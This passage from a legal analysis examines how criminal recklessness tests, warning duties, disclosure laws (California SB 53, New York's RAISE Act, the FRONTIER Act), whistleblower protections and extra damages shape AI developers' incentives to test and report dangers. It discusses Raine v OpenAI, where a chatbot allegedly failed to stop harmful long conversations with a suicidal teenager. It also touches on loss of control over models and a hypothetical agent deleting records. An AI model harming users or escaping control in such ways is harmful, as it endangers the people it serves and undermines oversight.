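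Suppose that if A releases its system without a warning, there is a 10 per cent chance of an accident and a 40 per cent chance that a prosecutor could prove from A's internal records that it foresaw the danger. A jury would always find that release unreasonable. If A warns customers who can protect themselves, the chance of an accident falls to 5 per cent, and the chance that a jury would find the release unreasonable falls to 50 per cent. A warning that nobody can act on changes neither of these chances.

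| What A does | Chance of an accident | Chance that a jury finds the release unreasonable | Chance of conviction under Cunningham | Chance of conviction under an objective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 10% | 100% | 4% | 10% |
| Warns customers who can protect themselves | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Gives a warning nobody can act on | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

With these figures, A does better to warn its customers under either test, but it gains much more from doing so under an objective test, where saying nothing would not protect it. Under Cunningham, A would do better to say nothing if the chance of proving its foresight from its records were below 25 per cent.

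The last row resembles many cases of misuse. If A announces that its model could help a stranger make a poison, the stranger's future victims can do little to protect themselves. The announcement may still be valuable to scientists and governments, but it raises A's chance of conviction from 4 to 10 per cent under Cunningham, whereas an objective test does not raise that chance.

Once A has published a danger and a way to test for it, a reasonable developer would know about both, just as a hospital should have known about cracked ampoules after the 1951 textbook in Roe. That makes it harder for a competitor, B, to excuse its ignorance in negligence. Under Cunningham, A's report matters to B only if someone at B reads it and connects it with B's own agent, so B has a reason not to read other companies' safety reports.

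A higher standard also applies to A's later models, which might discourage the industry from publishing anything. But a company that already has a good safeguard may gain by publishing it, because its competitors then have to pay for one too.

Claimants have begun to use AI companies' general warnings against them. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' executives at length to show that the companies know their systems are dangerous. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going very badly at about 25 per cent. The nonprofits seek an injunction, not damages, so they do not have to prove recklessness. In a prosecution under Cunningham,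 such statements would be weak evidence because they do not concern the release of any particular model.

The complaint also cites the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about their main risks, so treating such warnings as proof of recklessness would penalise a company for obeying the law.

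### Warning users and warning a regulator

A company that discovers a danger after selling a product often has a legal duty to warn the people who use it. In Walton v British Leyland (1978), a car manufacturer learned that wheels were coming off some of its cars. It told its dealers but did not warn the owners or recall the cars. A wheel later came off one of the cars on a motorway and caused a serious injury, and the High Court held the manufacturer negligent.

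American law has a similar duty. Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement on product liability, a seller must warn after a sale if a reasonable person would do so, which depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. The seller can identify the people who need a warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
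3. The seller can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them.

In the hospital's case, A easily meets all four conditions. It knows who its customer is and can send a message through the software. The second and third conditions are much harder to meet when the danger is that a user will attack a stranger.

Unlike users, a regulator can compare reports from several companies and notice the same failure in all of them. It can also receive details that would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact instructions that make a model explain how to produce a poison. But the hospital would not learn from a confidential report that it should keep backups, so A would still lose a claim for failing to warn. A's competitors would also learn nothing unless the regulator passed the information on, so the report does little to raise the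 standard expected of B.

### Raine v OpenAI

The two sides in Raine v OpenAI disagree about what OpenAI published as well as how it tested. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT that had turned to his wish to die. In its answer to his parents' lawsuit, quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI cites its published "safety scorecard" as evidence that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had passed its mental-health tests. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

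His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, argue that the tests were rushed and badly designed. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) says that OpenAI's preparedness team later described the process as "squeezed". It also cites a report that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5, in August 2025. In the tests reported there, GPT-4o responded acceptably to requests for self-harm instructions 100 per cent of the time when asked a single question, but only 73.5 per cent of the time over several rounds of conversation.

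The parents infer that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it designed the model for long conversations. If so, OpenAI resembles developer D, whose practice system did not match its customers' computers. The parents' main claims are for negligence and strict product liability, so they can win compensation by proving that the design was defective or the testing careless, whatever OpenAI's managers foresaw.

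Punitive damages are harder to win. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, which includes despicable conduct in "conscious disregard" of other people's safety. To win them, the parents need to show that OpenAI was closer to A than to D. Their best evidence is another publication, a blog post from the day they sued, in which OpenAI said it had learned over time that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations.

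The complaint calls the post an admission, but the post does not show when OpenAI learned of the problem. The parents accept that OpenAI may have discovered it before the release in May 2024 or in the months that followed. OpenAI's managers consciously ran the risk if they knew before Adam's death and kept offering the model unchanged. If they found out afterwards, the post is evidence only of what better testing would have shown. The GPT-5 report has the same limitation, because OpenAI published it four months after he died.

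Plaintiffs can also use OpenAI's claims about its safeguards against it. The complaint cites OpenAI's statement that its moderation software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy, and alleges that the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages. A company that advertises an accurate detector makes it easier to argue that it could have intervened.

A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised OpenAI not to publish the comparison or the blog post. But the parents could still have demanded the test results during the lawsuit. Some of Adam's conversations are also becoming public. OpenAI (2025) said that it had given the court his chat transcripts under seal, and that his family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

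The case is still at an early stage. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Raine is among the coordinated cases (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By late July there were about two dozen, and Swift reported that the number could soon reach 50 or more and that the litigation might last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the claimants' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). None of these reports mentions a trial date or a ruling on OpenAI's liability.

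### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

Requiring companies to publish what they find can leave the public with less information, because a company that must publish bad results has less reason to test. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reported this finding in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012).

A simplified example shows why. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a program they knew was safe. If they knew it was dangerous, they would each expect $40 of harm and pay only $60. The two possibilities are equally likely, so buyers who don't know which is true pay $80. The company can find out by running a test that costs $5 per copy, and it is not liable for any harm.

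If the company must by law publish the result, it will sell the program for $100 half the time and $60 half the time. The average is $80, the price it could have charged without testing, so it skips the test and saves the $5. If disclosure is voluntary, the company can announce a good result and charge $100, or hide a bad one and charge $80. The average is $90, so the test is worth buying. Buyers may become suspicious of companies that publish nothing, but as long as some companies find the test too expensive, buyers cannot be sure whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never tested.

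Once a company has the information, compulsory disclosure is better, because buyers can avoid a dangerous product or use it more carefully. But voluntary disclosure gives companies more reason to acquire the information. Polinsky and Shavell therefore conclude that either rule could be better overall.

They reach the same conclusion if companies are liable for negligence. A careful company does not pay for the harm its product still causes, so buyers still care how dangerous the product is. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm. If buyers can count on full compensation, the risk does not affect the price they will pay, and the company gains nothing by hiding the result. Compulsory and voluntary disclosure then work equally well.

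Compulsory disclosure can discourage companies from testing. The Cunningham standard makes this problem worse, because a company that must publish a bad result also has to publish the proof that it foresaw the danger. But this argument against compulsory disclosure depends on buyers paying more for products with good test results, and they have little reason to do so when the danger is to strangers. Companies would run few tests for such dangers even if disclosure were voluntary, so compulsory disclosure has fewer tests to discourage.

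Legislators can reduce much of the difficulty by requiring companies to test their systems as well as publish the results. A company could then no longer avoid bad results by refusing to test, although it might still choose a test that was unlikely to find anything.

### Duties to publish

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Unlike Illinois's SB 3444, the law does not offer immunity in exchange for publication.

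These duties partly fix the subjective test's weakness, because a company cannot keep its assessments entirely private and prosecutors have a dated record of some of what it knew. They also help courts apply an objective test by letting them compare one developer's methods with another's. But companies still choose most of the tests they run on their systems, and they can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

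The California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose D carelessly tests its model and then honestly announces that it poses no catastrophic risk. This would not be deceit in England, where an honest belief is a defence, but it could violate the California law because the belief was unreasonable. The California standard is objective, and it has no gap for developers who checked for a risk carelessly and concluded there was none.

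Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that does not monitor its models may never have anything to report. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face breach would not have qualified on that ground.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's Senate Bill 53. It requires similar publications but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Its effect on the two tests is much the same as that of Senate Bill 53, though a dedicated office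 might be better at noticing when a company reports suspiciously little.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, goes further. The text dated 22 July 2026 would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, have outsiders assess their risks, and pay for an independent audit every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt.

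Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards are adequate. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is similar to asking whether taking the risk was reasonable. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet this standard, unless it showed that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

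Under the FRONTIER Act, which is still a proposal, verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to put their warnings in writing. A developer that ignored a written warning could not easily deny having foreseen the danger, which would fix a weakness in the subjective test. The audits would also help courts apply an objective test. The main drawback is that verifiers might protect themselves by reporting every conceivable problem, making serious warnings hard to distinguish from routine ones.

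### Offences of hiding safety information

Legislators can punish a company for lying about what it knew, whether or not it foresaw an accident. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company responsible for a self-driving vehicle commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information, or withholds information that it had to provide. It commits a more serious offence if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

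The prosecution need not prove that anyone at the company foresaw the injury. The company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the offence. Tesco succeeded with a similar defence, so courts may again have to decide whether a junior employee's failure was also the company's.

The offence mainly addresses a weakness of the subjective test, because it exposes a company like A to prosecution for withholding bad results. On its own it does little about B, which has no bad results to withhold. The Act addresses this by requiring companies to satisfy the authorities about safety before their vehicles are authorised. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet interpreted the offences.

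An American case shows how a prosecution for concealment can work. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise sent the federal road safety regulator a report that left out the dragging.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors postponed the case for three years and will drop it if Cruise complies with the agreement. They did not have to prove that Cruise had foreseen that its car might drag someone. But the American offence requires an intention to obstruct or influence the investigation, so a company that carelessly left the dragging out of its report would not have committed it. The fine was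 minor compared with the other consequences. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### Protecting reports and repairs

Aviation regulators have taken the opposite approach by making it safer to report mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. It will also waive the penalty for a violation it discovers another way, if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

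European aviation rules, which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the European Union, use a different test. They withhold protection from people guilty of wilful misconduct and from those who showed both a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility. The second standard is closer to gross negligence than to Cunningham, and it shows that a reporting system can encourage honesty without excusing everyone who failed to foresee a danger.

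An equivalent rule for AI could stop courts from using a developer's report as evidence against it. This would partly remove the disincentive to report under both tests, but it creates a difficulty under Cunningham. If the rule protected only the report, a prosecutor could still obtain the engineers' original test results, so A would still be nervous about reporting. If it protected those results too, there might be no way to prove that A had foreseen the danger. Under an objective test, a prosecutor could still call experts to explain what a competent developer would have known. The law can therefore protect reports more generously when liability does not depend on whether the developer foresaw the danger.

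A related rule in American federal courts bars claimants from using a safety measure taken after an accident to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to stop companies from leaving a danger in place because fixing it would look like an admission. English courts have no general ban, but they do not treat a later precaution as proof that the earlier conduct was negligent. In 1869 Baron Bramwell rejected the idea that, because the world "gets wiser as it gets older", people were foolish before.

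The rule is most useful under an objective test, where a jury might think that a safeguard added after an accident should have been there before it. It matters less under Cunningham, because a repair after an accident is weak evidence of what the company foresaw. The rule has exceptions. A claimant can use the repair to prove that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. American courts usually admit a company's investigation of an accident, because finding the cause is not a repair. And if A corrects its agent after the first hospital's accident, a second hospital that is later injured by an old version can use the correction as evidence.

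California's protection is narrower still, because its supreme court decided in 1974 that the state's rule does not apply to strict product liability. The parents in Raine might therefore be able to use OpenAI's later safety improvements to support their product claims, but not to prove negligence.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may disclose a danger when their company will not. The amended complaint in Raine relies partly on former OpenAI staff, including William Saunders, a research engineer who described some safety work as "rushed and not very solid". Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported on the agreements in May that year, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

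California's Senate Bill 53 protects AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, and must share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

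That last requirement helps to fix a weakness in the subjective test. When A's tester found the deletion and her manager never opened the report, nobody senior enough to make the company guilty had foreseen the danger. If the concern had gone to the directors, they would have had to act on it or knowingly ignore it. A report is less essential under an objective test, but it is still useful evidence that someone competent could see the danger.

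The protection does not help at B, where nobody has noticed anything. It also covers only some employees and only catastrophic risks, so an engineer worried about one hospital's records would have to rely on general employment law. In Britain, for example, the law has since 1999 protected workers who disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety, if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Managers might respond to any such law by telling fewer people about bad results, although doing so would suggest that they understood what the results meant.

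### Extra damages for failing to investigate or disclose

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could require a developer that loses a lawsuit to pay damages beyond the victim's usual compensation if it failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident. Under a milder version, it would owe the extra damages only if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. This would reverse the usual pattern, in which a company pays more if it knew about a problem than if it never looked for one.

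The strict version would fix more of the subjective test's flaws, because neither A's silence nor B's ignorance would save them money. It would also penalise C if C's careful monitoring had missed an incident. The milder version excuses C, and in effect adds an objective test to the existing rules. Under both versions, a developer owes the extra damages only if it first loses a lawsuit, so they are no threat if victims never discover that an AI model was involved. Disclosing an incident may give victims the evidence they need to sue.

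He also proposes extra damages for developers that did not regularly employ competent, independent outsiders to investigate the kind of risk that caused the harm. This works under both tests. An outsider can find what B's engineers overlooked, and can see that D's practice system is unlike a real hospital's. Once the outsider reports a danger, the company has foreseen it. But the outsiders have to be independent in practice, and Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the large developers founded many of the leading evaluation groups.

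After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of a developer that had not hired such investigators could be personally liable for the harm. This is meant to address the problem that a bankrupt company cannot pay. An executive could not pay either, but might be more careful with their own savings at stake than with the company's money. The penalty depends on whether the developer hired investigators, so it fixes the problems with both tests without requiring proof of what any executive foresaw.

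His remaining suggestion would penalise a developer for not using a concrete safety precaution that at least one comparable developer had adopted, if the omission plausibly led to a catastrophe. This would strengthen an objective test by making one company's published safeguard a standard for the rest, and it would apply to B even if nobody there had read about the safeguard. But companies might informally agree not to be the first to adopt an expensive precaution, and a court might punish a developer for rejecting one that had looked useless at the time.

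Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing, and that the law must require developers to investigate these capabilities' risks and give independent people the power to check that they do. He adds that liability can make a company more dangerous after a disaster, because a developer facing ruinous damages has little left to lose and may race to release a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive.
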